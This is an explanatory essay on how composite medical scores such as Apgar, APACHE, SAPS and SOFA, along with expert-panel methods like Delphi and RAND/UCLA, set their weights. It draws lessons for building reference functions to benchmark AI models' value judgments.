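# Composite risk scores built from clinician judgment, and their lessons for benchmarks of AI value judgments

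## What a composite health index is and what its numbers can mean

A composite health index is a rule that combines several measurements of a case, usually a patient or a state of health, into one number. Hospitals use such indices to decide who needs attention first, researchers use them to compare treatments, and health economists use them to weigh length of life against quality of life. For some indices, a clinician or a panel of clinicians chose what to include and how much each part counts. For others, the builders based those choices on records of who died or on surveys of the public. People who test AI models now face the same problem, because they need a reference for judging a model's answer about which of two patients is worse off.

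Birth attendants in almost every country give newborns an Apgar score, a composite index simple enough to describe in full. Virginia Apgar, an anesthetist at Columbia University in New York, introduced it in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (1953). She listed all the objective signs of a newborn's condition and kept five that an observer could read easily without interfering with the baby's care: heart rate, respiratory effort, reflex irritability (the response to a catheter in the nose and throat), muscle tone and colour. Sixty seconds after birth, the observer gives each sign 0, 1 or 2 points and adds up the points. A total of 10 indicates the best possible condition.

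The following two newborns are invented, and their scores use the levels in the chart that *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025) adapts from current teaching materials.

| Sign | Newborn A | Points | Newborn B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 120 a minute | 2 | 80 a minute | 1 |
| Respiratory effort | weak, irregular | 1 | weak, irregular | 1 |
| Reflex irritability | grimaces | 1 | cries | 2 |
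| Muscle tone | some flexion | 1 | active flexion | 2 |
| Colour | blue hands and feet only | 1 | blue all over | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 6 |

Both babies score 6, which Apgar classed as fair condition. She found heart rate the most important of the five signs and colour "by far the most unsatisfactory", but each can add up to two points. A would lead by 8 to 7 if heart rate counted twice, and B would lead by 6 to 5 if colour were left out. The babies tie only because the score weights colour and heart rate equally, which is as much a judgment as any other choice of weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices that rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements".

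Equal weights can also be unequal in effect. Apgar noted that a baby's blueness fades as breathing and heart rate pick up, so colour partly repeats two of the other signs. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, because two items that track the same thing give it their combined weight. On that reading, up to six of the ten points concern how well oxygen is reaching the body. Jackson suggests that Apgar kept colour because it lags behind the other signs. A blue baby with a good pulse and strong breathing is probably recovering, whereas a blue baby with a poor pulse has been in trouble for some time. But the total loses this information, because it doesn't show the combination of signs that produced it.

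### The parts of an index

Apgar's five signs are the *items* of the index, and the grades 0, 1 and 2 are their *levels*. Levels are coarser than the things they describe. For example, heart rates of 95 and 40 both score 1 point. Apgar was unsure how to rate three babies with heart rates above 140, two of whom also had an irregular beat, and gave them the full 2 points for heart rate. A *weight* is how much one unit of an item adds to or subtracts from the index. In Apgar's index, every weight is 1.

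The *rule of combination* is addition, so a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. A newborn with no heartbeat and full marks on everything else, though physiologically impossible, would total 8, "good condition" in Apgar's grouping. Multiplying the items would give 0. Addition also gives the same total to patients with quite different patterns of scores, as Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015) describe in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*. Apgar's five signs, each scored 0, 1 or 2, make 243 possible patterns but only 11 totals, and 45 of those patterns total 6.

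*Cut-offs* turn the number into a category or an action. In *Assessing the postnatal condition*, Mense, Nögel and colleagues (2025) looked for a score at or below which staff should call in more experienced help. Staff had scored the 2,093 newborns in their data, most of them very premature, with an updated version of Apgar's items. A score of 4 or less at one minute identified 51% of the babies who went on to need intubation, chest compressions or epinephrine (the sensitivity) and correctly excluded 86% of those who did not (the specificity). With a cut-off of 7 or less, sensitivity rose to 84% and specificity fell to 52%. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad it is to miss a baby who needs help compared with making a needless call, which the data don't measure.

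The last part is the *intended use*. Apgar wanted to compare obstetric practices, kinds of pain relief and methods of resuscitation, so her results are averages over groups. After cesarean section, for example, 83 babies whose mothers had spinal anesthesia averaged 8.0, and 54 whose mothers had general anesthesia averaged 5.0. Jackson traces how others later read the score as a record of an individual child's brain damage, and even as part of an explanation of criminal behaviour in adulthood. *The Apgar Score* (2015), a policy statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, denies that the score predicts death or neurological outcome in an individual newborn and warns against using it for that.

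### Outcomes, judgments and preferences

Apgar set the points herself and only afterwards checked the totals against deaths. According to the OECD handbook, most composite indicators use equal weights, as hers did. A builder can instead fit the weights to one of three quite different targets.

The numbers can predict an outcome. Mense and colleagues regressed the number of resuscitation measures a baby was receiving at five minutes on the five signs at one minute. Each extra point for chest movement was associated with 0.48 fewer measures, each point for heart rate with 0.47 fewer and each point for reflexes with 0.38 fewer. Muscle tone and colour dropped out of the regression. Applied to the two invented newborns, these weights put A ahead by less than a tenth of a measure, though this is only an illustration because the study had redefined some levels. An index used this way is wrong when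 its prediction doesn't match what happened, for example when it predicts little need for help and the baby needs a lot.

However, outcomes can also depend on what clinicians decide and do. The measures that Mense and colleagues counted were decisions by clinicians who could see the baby. Deaths are also affected by clinicians' actions. When a large American study found that the five-minute score predicted death better than the one-minute score, Apgar argued for keeping both. Jackson recounts her reasoning that clinicians help babies with low early scores, and when that help works, it weakens the link between the score and death.

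A builder can instead fit the index to experts' judgments of cases. The Glycemia Risk Index, a 0 to 100 index of glucose control, is based on clinicians' rankings of glucose records. Avila and colleagues describe another example, in which clinical experts used patients' test results to rate the probability that each had a disease. The researchers then used those ratings to derive weights for a symptom questionnaire. An index of this kind is wrong when it orders or spaces cases differently from the experts. A patient who does unexpectedly well afterwards does not refute it. The experts may be mistaken about patients, and an index that matches their judgments perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

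The third target is people's preferences between states of health, the source of most weights for quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Such a weight is wrong if it misreports what the people surveyed would choose, or if they misunderstood the question. Death rates cannot reveal either error. The survey may also have asked the wrong people, and Avila and colleagues note that researchers have not settled whether to ask patients or the general population.

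### Order and amount

According to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in a 1946 article in *Science*. The numbers on an *ordinal* scale give only an order, as with the hardness of minerals. An *interval* scale has equal steps but no true zero. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale has both equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores, such as the sum of a set of points, as ordinal.

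Two groups of babies with the same average Apgar score can have very different risks of death. In the Swedish cohort study *Association between Apgar scores of 7 to 9 and neonatal mortality*, babies with a 9 at ten minutes had 4.8 times the odds of dying of babies with a 10, and babies with a 7 had 29.8 times the odds. If three babies on one ward all score 9, and three on another score 10, 10 and 7, both wards average 9. But the average odds of dying, relative to a baby with a 10, are 4.8 on the first ward and 10.6 on the second.

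Using ranks is even worse. Suppose we rank the three scores that occur, with 10 first, 9 second and 7 third, and add up the ranks on each ward. The first ward gets 6 and the second gets 5, so the ward with the higher risk now looks better. Ranking places a 9 halfway between a 10 and a 7, but measured by odds it is about an eighth of the way from 10 to 7.

Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly Stevens's scale types should limit the choice of statistics. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that people who choose statistics by these types ignore old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Apgar averaged her ordinal points, and a three-point gap between two kinds of anesthesia probably reflects a real difference however the levels are spaced. But a gap of 0.3 might disappear with a different spacing, so it is sensible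 to recompute the averages with one.

### Checking an index

*Content validity* is whether experts accept that the items and levels cover what the index is supposed to describe. The *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* has reviewers assess this before they test how the items relate to one another. It restricts those later tests to scales whose items all reflect one underlying condition, as the items of an anxiety questionnaire do. Apgar's signs together make up the newborn's condition, so a weak correlation between two of them is not a defect.

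*Predictive validity* is how well the index forecasts an outcome such as death. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scores higher than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits an ordinal index. Low Apgar scores are bad, so the AUROC for death is the chance that a baby who died scored lower than one who survived. In Apgar's first series, 9 of 65 babies scoring 0 to 2 died, as did 2 of 182 scoring 3 to 7 and 1 of 772 scoring 8 to 10. Comparing each baby who died with each survivor, and counting pairs in the same group as half, gives an AUROC of about 0.90. That is high, though it rests on twelve deaths, and it is consistent with the warning against individual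 prognosis, since 56 of the 65 babies in the lowest-scoring group lived.

The two kinds of validity don't always go together, because an index can predict outcomes tolerably well even with a bad item in it. Fair, Furness and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis*, concluded that observers cannot judge the colour item accurately in babies with darker skin. They also found that a total Apgar score of 3 or less was associated with death in every ethnic group, although in one study of 6.8 million births low scores distinguished high risk from low risk less well among Black infants than among white infants.

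A composite index can also forecast tolerably with bad weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that giving every predictor the same weight is quite robust and predicts better than clinical intuition. Similarly, in the newborn data of Mense and colleagues, the sum of all five signs and the sum of only three had the same AUROC for intubation at five minutes, 0.78. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the weights correctly reflect how much one thing should count against another.

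Agreement statistics measure how closely judges agree, where judges are the people whose ratings, rankings or choices are used to build or test an index. *Kappa* measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two observers sort 100 babies into pink and not pink and agree on 80. If each calls half the babies pink, chance alone would give 50 agreements, and kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. If each calls 90 of them pink, chance would give 82 agreements, and kappa is slightly below zero. The second case is plausible, since health workers interviewed for *Understanding stakeholder perspectives on Apgar score, cyanosis and identifying jaundice* described healthy babies often getting an automatic 9.

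The *intraclass correlation* measures agreement between judges who rate cases on a numerical scale. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between judges or noise. Averaging the ratings of several judges raises it. In *Teamwork and Adherence to Guideline on Newborn Resuscitation*, neonatologists rated videos of teams caring for newborns, and the intraclass correlation was 0.69 for a single rater and 0.81 for the mean of two. The intraclass correlation cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share.

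### Where no answer is simply correct

An AI model's answer about the normal heart rate of a newborn can be checked against a reference, but whether newborn A or newborn B is in worse condition depends on how the signs are weighted. The two tie under Apgar's rule, B is worse if heart rate counts double, and A is worse if colour does not count. Whoever marks the model's reply therefore has to use some set of weights. Without a written rule, the marker can change the weights from one case to the next or adjust them to favour a reply that sounds well reasoned.

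A *reference value function* is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives each case or option a value, which researchers compare with an AI's ratings or choices. When the AI ranks two cases in the opposite order from the function, researchers can tell whether the cases are nearly equal or very different, provided the function's scale shows how far apart cases are as well as their order. They can also work out why the AI disagrees. A model that keeps favouring babies like A over babies like B is probably giving more weight to heart rate, or less to reflexes and tone, than the function does.

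The meaning of a disagreement between a model and the function depends on how the function was built. If its builders fitted it to deaths, the model may have made a poor forecast. If they fitted it to clinicians' rankings or the public's preferences, the model has departed from those people's views. That may or may not be a fault, and it is hardly one where the people themselves were split. According to the OECD handbook, a composite can be valid without any objective way to set its weights, as long as the whole process is transparent and the builders state their aims at the start. For a test of an AI's judgment, meeting that standard would include publishing, before any model answers, how many points of colour the function treats as equal to one point of heart rate.

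## How expert panels reach agreement: Delphi and the RAND/UCLA method

Virginia Apgar chose her five signs and their equal weights by herself. People who want an index to reflect more than one person's judgment usually ask a panel, and then need a way to reach one answer when panellists disagree. In the Delphi method, panellists rate anonymously, see how the group answered, and rate again. Medical researchers have adapted it in several ways, including the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method.

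Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an experiment they had run in the early 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360, which reduced the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from 100 to about 2. The experiment showed that the procedure could bring experts' estimates closer together, but not whether it made them more accurate, because the true number is unknown.

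### Round by round

The organiser first picks a panel. Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the median of any panel's numerical estimates is guaranteed to be at least as close to the true answer as half of the individual estimates are. If the true answer is above the median, for example, every estimate below the median is further off. The median can still be far from the true answer, and if everyone guesses too low, the median will be too low as well.

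Each panellist then answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. Dalkey wanted anonymity because discussions tend to follow whoever talks most, and he saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone outside that middle half to defend their answer or reconsider it. Panellists near the median never have to justify their answers, which puts some pressure on the others to change theirs.

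The panel rates again, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing or their spread falls below a limit the organiser chooses. According to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' forecasting textbook, two or three rounds are usually enough, and experts are more likely to drop out as the rounds go on. If the dissenters leave, agreement rises even though no one has changed their mind. The median of the last round is the group's answer, and the panel doesn't have to be unanimous.

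The "modified" Delphi used in medical studies typically adds a meeting. In the RAND/UCLA method, as Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) describe it in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, panellists first receive a review of the research. They then rate a fixed list of cases at home, meet to discuss the results, and rate the cases again. The process ends after these two rounds, even if the panellists still disagree. Fitch and colleagues distinguish this from the nominal group technique, in which participants instead write down their own ideas, read them out in turn, discuss them, and then rank or rate them privately. The RAND/UCLA method also differs from the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, which continue until the participants agree on a written statement.

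The meeting gives up some of the protection that Delphi's inventors wanted. In one of Dalkey's experiments, graduate students estimated the answers to 20 almanac-style questions. Groups that used questionnaires came closer than groups that talked on 13 of the 20 questions, a gap that chance could easily produce. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control the bias of a discussion. Medical panellists also have more to gain from talking than the students had, because they can bring up relevant trials and check whether they all have the same patient in mind.

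### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed their method in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors perform procedures patients don't need and how often patients go without ones they do. Randomised trials are the best evidence on who needs a procedure, but they rarely cover the full variety of patients doctors see, so the method uses an expert panel to fill the gaps.

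Researchers write a list of "indications", each describing a type of patient in enough detail that one answer should hold for everyone who fits it. An example is a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries but not in the most critical stretch, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery.

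Panels have 7 to 15 members, and the early ones had nine. For each indication, a panellist rates the procedure from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), without considering cost. A rating of 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist can't judge. This is a problem for anyone who later treats the ratings as quantities, because being unable to judge isn't a position on the scale.

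At the meeting, each panellist has a form showing their own first-round ratings and the spread of ratings across the panel. The moderator asks about the indications on which ratings differ most. Sometimes the panellists discover that they were picturing different patients, and they can redefine the indication. In one of the manual's examples, a panel separated patients with a negative stress test from those with an inconclusive one. Fitch and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "artifactual", and the second round is meant to remove it and leave the real disagreement. The moderator stresses that the panellists don't have to reach consensus.

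A procedure is rated appropriate for an indication if the final median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. Panellists may then rate which of the appropriate procedures are also necessary, meaning that failing to offer them would be improper care. The method classifies procedures for each kind of patient but doesn't produce weights, so someone still has to work out how much each feature of the patient affected the ratings.

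### When nine ratings count as disagreement

Under the classic rule, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members rate an indication from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. It agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median, and some panels meet neither condition.

Because the classic rule depends on whole numbers of people, it doesn't carry over neatly to panels of 10 or 14. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore devised a formula for panels of any size. It uses the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, P30 and P70:

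Range = P70 − P30

Threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between P30 and P70 from 5)

The panel disagrees if the range exceeds the threshold. The threshold is lowest when the ratings centre on 5, where a given spread is most likely to split the panellists for and against operating.

The three panels below are invented. With nine ratings in ascending order, P30 lies four-tenths of the way from the third to the fourth, and P70 lies six-tenths of the way from the sixth to the seventh.

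| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ratings of 1–3 and of 7–9 | 0 and 7 | 4 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| Disagreement, classic rule | no | yes | yes |
| P30 and P70 | 7.0 and 8.0 | 3.0 and 8.0 | 4.6 and 8.0 |
| Range | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Threshold | 6.10 | 3.10 | 4.30 |
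| Disagreement, formula | no | yes | no |

Panels A and B have the same median, but A thinks the operation is appropriate and B is split almost evenly. Both rules detect the split and classify B as "uncertain". Panel C is the same as B except that one sceptic's rating has moved from 3 to 7. The classic rule still gives "uncertain", but the formula gives "appropriate". Fitch and colleagues tend to prefer the formula's result in such cases, because most of the ratings are at one end of the scale. Yet a third of panel C believes that the operation would do more harm than good. How large a minority must be to block a verdict is a value judgment, and here two constants set that threshold without making the judgment explicit.

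The Madrid researchers chose those constants because they best reproduced the classic rule's results on existing ratings. RAND's researchers had settled on the classic rule only after trying several definitions on different sets of data. Under one of the stricter definitions, a panel disagreed only if one member gave a 1 and another gave a 9, so neither B nor C would have counted as disagreement. A looser definition required just one rating in each outer band.

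In practice, the choice between the two surviving rules rarely matters. In the first tests, they gave different answers on 96 of 5,566 indications, or less than 2%. The larger danger is that organisers can change a verdict by choosing the definition of consensus after the ratings are collected. Delphi's looser stopping rule leaves even more room for this, and RAND acknowledges in its manual for the method that researchers have little guidance.

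### Whether another panel would agree

A panel's judgments are of limited use if a second panel with the same credentials would have reached different ones. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* by running the RAND/UCLA method three times for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (bypass surgery or angioplasty) and hysterectomy. For each procedure, they randomly drew three nine-member panels, balanced by type of expert, from experts nominated by specialist societies. The three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

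| Judgment | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94% and 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92% and 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70% and 74% | 0.51 |

After kappa corrects for chance, the revascularization and hysterectomy panels did about equally well at agreeing on which uses were inappropriate. Both got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Raw agreement is much higher in the top row than in the bottom one because the revascularization panels would have agreed more often by chance. Calculating back from the figures gives chance agreement of about 90% for revascularization, presumably because the panels rated few scenarios inappropriate, and a little over 50% for hysterectomy. The revascularization panels were much more consistent about when the procedure was necessary.

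Fitch and colleagues conjecture that the method is most reliable when panellists can extrapolate from solid trials, as they could for revascularization but not for hysterectomy. The raw percentages are consistent with this, but the two kappas for inappropriate use don't support it, because they are nearly equal (0.52 and 0.51).

When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to people who had undergone the procedures, the proportion of cases rated inappropriate varied by 100 percent, meaning roughly that one panel's criteria flagged twice as many operations as another's. The proportion rated necessary varied by 20 percent. They concluded that the criteria may help to compare populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. A benchmark that marks an AI model right or wrong on single cases is closer to directing individual care than to comparing populations.

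Shekelle and colleagues drew their panels from a common pool, so the differences between them came largely from chance. Choosing different kinds of expert can shift the results systematically. Fitch and colleagues report that panellists who perform a procedure rate it highest, doctors in related specialities come next, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. They therefore recommend mixed panels, but somebody has to decide on the mix. An American panel on bypass surgery and angioplasty had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one who doesn't, and two internists, so two-thirds of its members came from the specialities that carry out the treatments.

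### From agreement to correctness

Agreement is some evidence of accuracy. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error of a group's first-round median rose in proportion to the spread of its answers. For any single question, though, the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.26. The errors were also larger than random scatter around the truth would explain, so the members must have shared some bias.

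Later evidence has supported medical panels' judgments in a few tests. Fitch and colleagues describe a 1984 panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear the arteries of the neck, which had only one randomised trial to draw on. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none of its ratings. Those 44 indications covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed. In another study, among patients who needed revascularization (a procedure to restore blood flow) by a panel's criteria, those who received it were less likely to die. This evidence is weaker because the patients doctors did not treat may have been sicker in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

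Feedback between rounds makes agreement harder to interpret. Dalkey's students moved a long way towards the middle of the group after they saw its median and quartiles, but the medians became only a little more accurate. In one comparison, a group that received feedback improved on 8 of 20 questions and got worse on 5, while a group that answered again a day later without feedback improved on 9 and got worse on 9. Feedback seems to have reduced the error slightly and the spread much more, so the spread before anyone sees the group's answer is probably the better guide to how much the experts know. Studies that publish only their final level of agreement omit this initial spread.

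How much a student changed an answer depended on its distance from both the group's median and the truth. The first effect seems to reflect conformity and the second knowledge, but Dalkey could separate them only because he had the right answers. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaire methods should replace it.

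No reference work gives the correct number of points for a newborn's colour. Dalkey admitted that Delphi's validity was much less clear for value judgments, but he doubted that a company's policy makers would consider any other set of objectives as good as their own. He proposed three signs that a group is estimating something real: individual answers cluster, they converge after feedback, and similar groups reach similar results.

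Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, looked for these signs in two groups of students who rated what matters in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings mostly formed a single peak, they converged about as much as factual estimates do, and the two groups' results were highly correlated. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits values as well as facts. But students at one university have a lot in common, and any prejudice they all held would have produced the same three results. Convergence is an especially weak sign because conformity alone can produce it.

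Someone building an index can reply that it is partly a convention, so agreement is part of the panel's aim. Hospitals can compare newborns only if they all score colour the same way, and a rule that experts accept makes this possible even if another rule would have worked equally well. A panellist who moves from 4 to 6 for the sake of a common standard has made no error. Dalkey also found that groups accept Delphi results more readily than the results of open discussion, which is an advantage if acceptance is the aim.

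The reply works only if the people who must use the convention also accept it, and agreement within the panel can't show that they do. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked practising physicians how appropriate coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, is after a heart attack. The physicians agreed with the experts for most indications, but those in New York and those who worked for health maintenance organisations rated the procedure as less appropriate than others did.

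In *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, physicians as a group matched an official panel's verdicts on 84% of indications. Individual physicians' agreement with the panel varied widely, with weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, ranging from 0.05 to 0.76. The physicians did not agree with one another on 16 of the 36 indications that the panel had called appropriate. An AI model that differed from the panel on those 16 would be doing what many practising doctors also do.

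## Intensive care scores: from expert points to mortality data

To turn a panel's verdicts into an index, somebody has to decide how many points each finding is worth. Intensive care doctors have assigned such points since about 1980, and unlike most index builders, they can check their choices against large numbers of deaths. APACHE began with points chosen by clinicians and later took its weights from patient data. SOFA has kept its expert-chosen points for thirty years, and the people who revised it in 2025 followed a written rule for conflicts between expert judgment and mortality data.

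### APACHE and SAPS

A team at George Washington University began work on the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) in 1978. They wanted to describe groups of patients in intensive care units (ICUs), where one patient can be much sicker than another with the same diagnosis. For the first version, published in 1981, a group of experienced ICU clinicians agreed on 34 physiological variables and on how many points each abnormality should add to the total (Wagner and Draper, 1984, *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement*).

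The clinicians assigned points in uneven steps because they thought the danger rose unevenly. In the later APACHE II chart, for example, a patient who breathes 12 to 24 times a minute gets no points. A rate of 25 to 34 adds 1 point, 35 to 49 adds 3, and 50 or more adds 4. For slow breathing, 10 or 11 adds 1, 6 to 9 adds 2, and 5 or fewer adds 4. Staff scored the worst value of each variable in the first 24 hours and added up the points. They counted unmeasured variables as normal, assuming that someone would have measured any that were likely to be seriously abnormal.

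Among the first 600 patients at George Washington, the total score was strongly related to whether a patient left hospital alive. Patients there averaged 16 points, while patients with similar diagnoses in a community hospital's ICU averaged 7, because most of the community hospital's patients were in the ICU only for observation.

Thirty-four variables were too many for routine use, so for APACHE II the team used clinical judgment to pick 12 that hospitals measure often and reliably and that together cover the vital organs. They kept the original points "with slight modifications" and added points for age and severe chronic disease. According to *APACHE II* (1985), the total runs from 0 to 71, and it closely tracked the risk of death among 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals. Wagner and Draper add that the short version was slightly more closely related to survival than the long one, so the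 other 22 variables had contributed little to prediction.

Dropping items also changes the weight of those that remain. Medical Algorithms, a reference site, lists only one neurological variable among the original 34. Each variable was worth at most 4 points, so coma could supply about 3% of the maximum physiology score. In APACHE II, the points for coma equal 15 minus the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye opening, speech and movement from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). Coma can therefore supply 12 of the 60 physiology points, or 20%.

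The weights in APACHE III were estimated from mortality data. *The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) describes data on 17,440 admissions to 40 American hospitals, 26 of them chosen at random. The resulting index has a maximum of 299 points, so its items are best compared with those in APACHE II as shares of each index's maximum.

| Item | Most points in APACHE II | Share of 71 | Most points in APACHE III | Share of 299 |
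|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 12 | 17% | 48 | 16% |
| Age | 6 | 8% | 24 | 8% |
| Blood pressure | 4 | 6% | 23 | 8% |
| White blood cell count | 4 | 6% | 19 | 6% |
| Sodium | 4 | 6% | 4 | 1% |
| Hematocrit (red cells as a share of blood volume) | 4 | 6% | 3 | 1% |

The older index's points for coma and age hold up well as predictors of death. The index went wrong where it gave different measurements the same maximum of 4 points. Blood pressure, for example, should have counted several times as much as sodium or hematocrit. The comparison is rough, because few patients reach the maximums and a regression gives an item less weight when other items already provide the same information.

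The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), developed in France, also moved from expert points to weights based on mortality data. Le Gall and colleagues published it in 1984 with 14 variables, scored as in APACHE. For SAPS II, in 1993, they estimated the weights by logistic regression on data from 12 countries.

Weights estimated from deaths go out of date. In the new data collected for SAPS 3, the number of deaths differed significantly from what SAPS II predicted. This is a failure of *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome happens. An index can lose calibration and still rank patients well. *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?* (Soares and Dongelmans, 2017) points out that APACHE II is based on patients admitted between 1979 and 1982. If care has improved since then, a mediocre ICU can have a lower death rate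 than predicted and look excellent.

### SOFA: six organs, four points each

A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew up the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) at a consensus conference in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. According to the review *The SOFA score*, the group wanted to describe how organ failure develops over time, in groups or in single patients, not to predict who would die, though they accepted that any such measure would bear some relation to death. *The upcoming SOFA 2.0 score* (Besen, Kalil and colleagues, 2025) argues that SOFA could never have been a full prognostic score, because survival also depends on patients' earlier health and on how the ICU is organised.

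SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24. The table compares the main original cut-offs, as reproduced in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, with those of the 2025 revision, SOFA-2. The table leaves out some alternative criteria, such as urine output.

| System and measure | SOFA: 1, 2, 3 and 4 points | SOFA-2: 1, 2, 3 and 4 points |
|---|---|---|
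| Lungs: oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | at or below 400, 300, 200, 100 | at or below 300, 225, 150, 75 |
| Clotting: platelets (thousands per microlitre) | at or below 150, 100, 50, 20 | at or below 150, 100, 80, 50 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | from 1.2, 2.0, 6.0, 12.0 | above 1.2, 3.0, 6.0, 12.0 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL) | from 1.2, 2.0, 3.5, 5.0 | above 1.2, 2.0, 3.5; 4 points for needing dialysis |
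| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 13–14, 10–12, 6–9, below 6 | 13–14, 9–12, 6–8, 3–5 |
| Circulation: blood pressure, then drugs to support it (norepinephrine in micrograms per kg per minute) | low pressure; dobutamine or low-dose dopamine; norepinephrine up to 0.1; above 0.1 | low pressure; norepinephrine up to 0.2; up to 0.4; above 0.4 or a mechanical pump |

A hypothetical patient with a platelet count of 40, an oxygen ratio of 350 and nothing else wrong scores 4 in total under both the original SOFA and SOFA-2, but for different reasons. The original gives 3 points for clotting and 1 for the lungs, while SOFA-2 gives 4 for clotting and none for the lungs.

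The 1994 group deliberately left the gut out of SOFA. *Application Prospect of the SOFA Score and Related Modification Research Progress* reports that the group believed infection damages the gut before any other organ, but had no simple, reliable way to measure how well the gut is working. SOFA therefore covers the organs that doctors thought important and could also measure easily.

### Whether a point means the same in every organ

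Adding the six grades gives a point for the brain the same weight as a point for the liver. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) studied 29,820 admissions to four Swedish ICUs in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*. On the first day, each extra SOFA-2 point for the brain multiplied the odds of dying within 30 days by 1.60, more than a point for any other organ. The liver and clotting grades predicted death least well. Each extra point on the total, whichever organ it came from, multiplied the odds by 1.35.

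If every step had the same effect, four points for the brain would multiply the odds of death by about 6.6, while four points of average effect would multiply them by about 3.3. Helleberg and colleagues also found that a model using the six grades separately fitted the deaths better than one using the total.

A much smaller study, *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* (Deveci, Boran and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It followed 222 patients in a Turkish ICU, 128 of whom died there. Coma and the need for drugs to support blood pressure each predicted death after adjustment for the other measurements, but platelets and bilirubin did not.

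SOFA points are intended to describe the degree of organ failure, so someone who uses them that way can argue that death rates are the wrong test, because a liver can be failing badly whether or not the patient dies. But the equal weights between organs then need some other support, such as clinicians comparing patients and judging 3 points for the liver to be as serious as 3 for the brain. The accounts of the 2025 revision describe no such comparison. Experts judged the levels within each organ, and the weights between organs seem to follow from the decision to score every organ on the same scale and add the scores.

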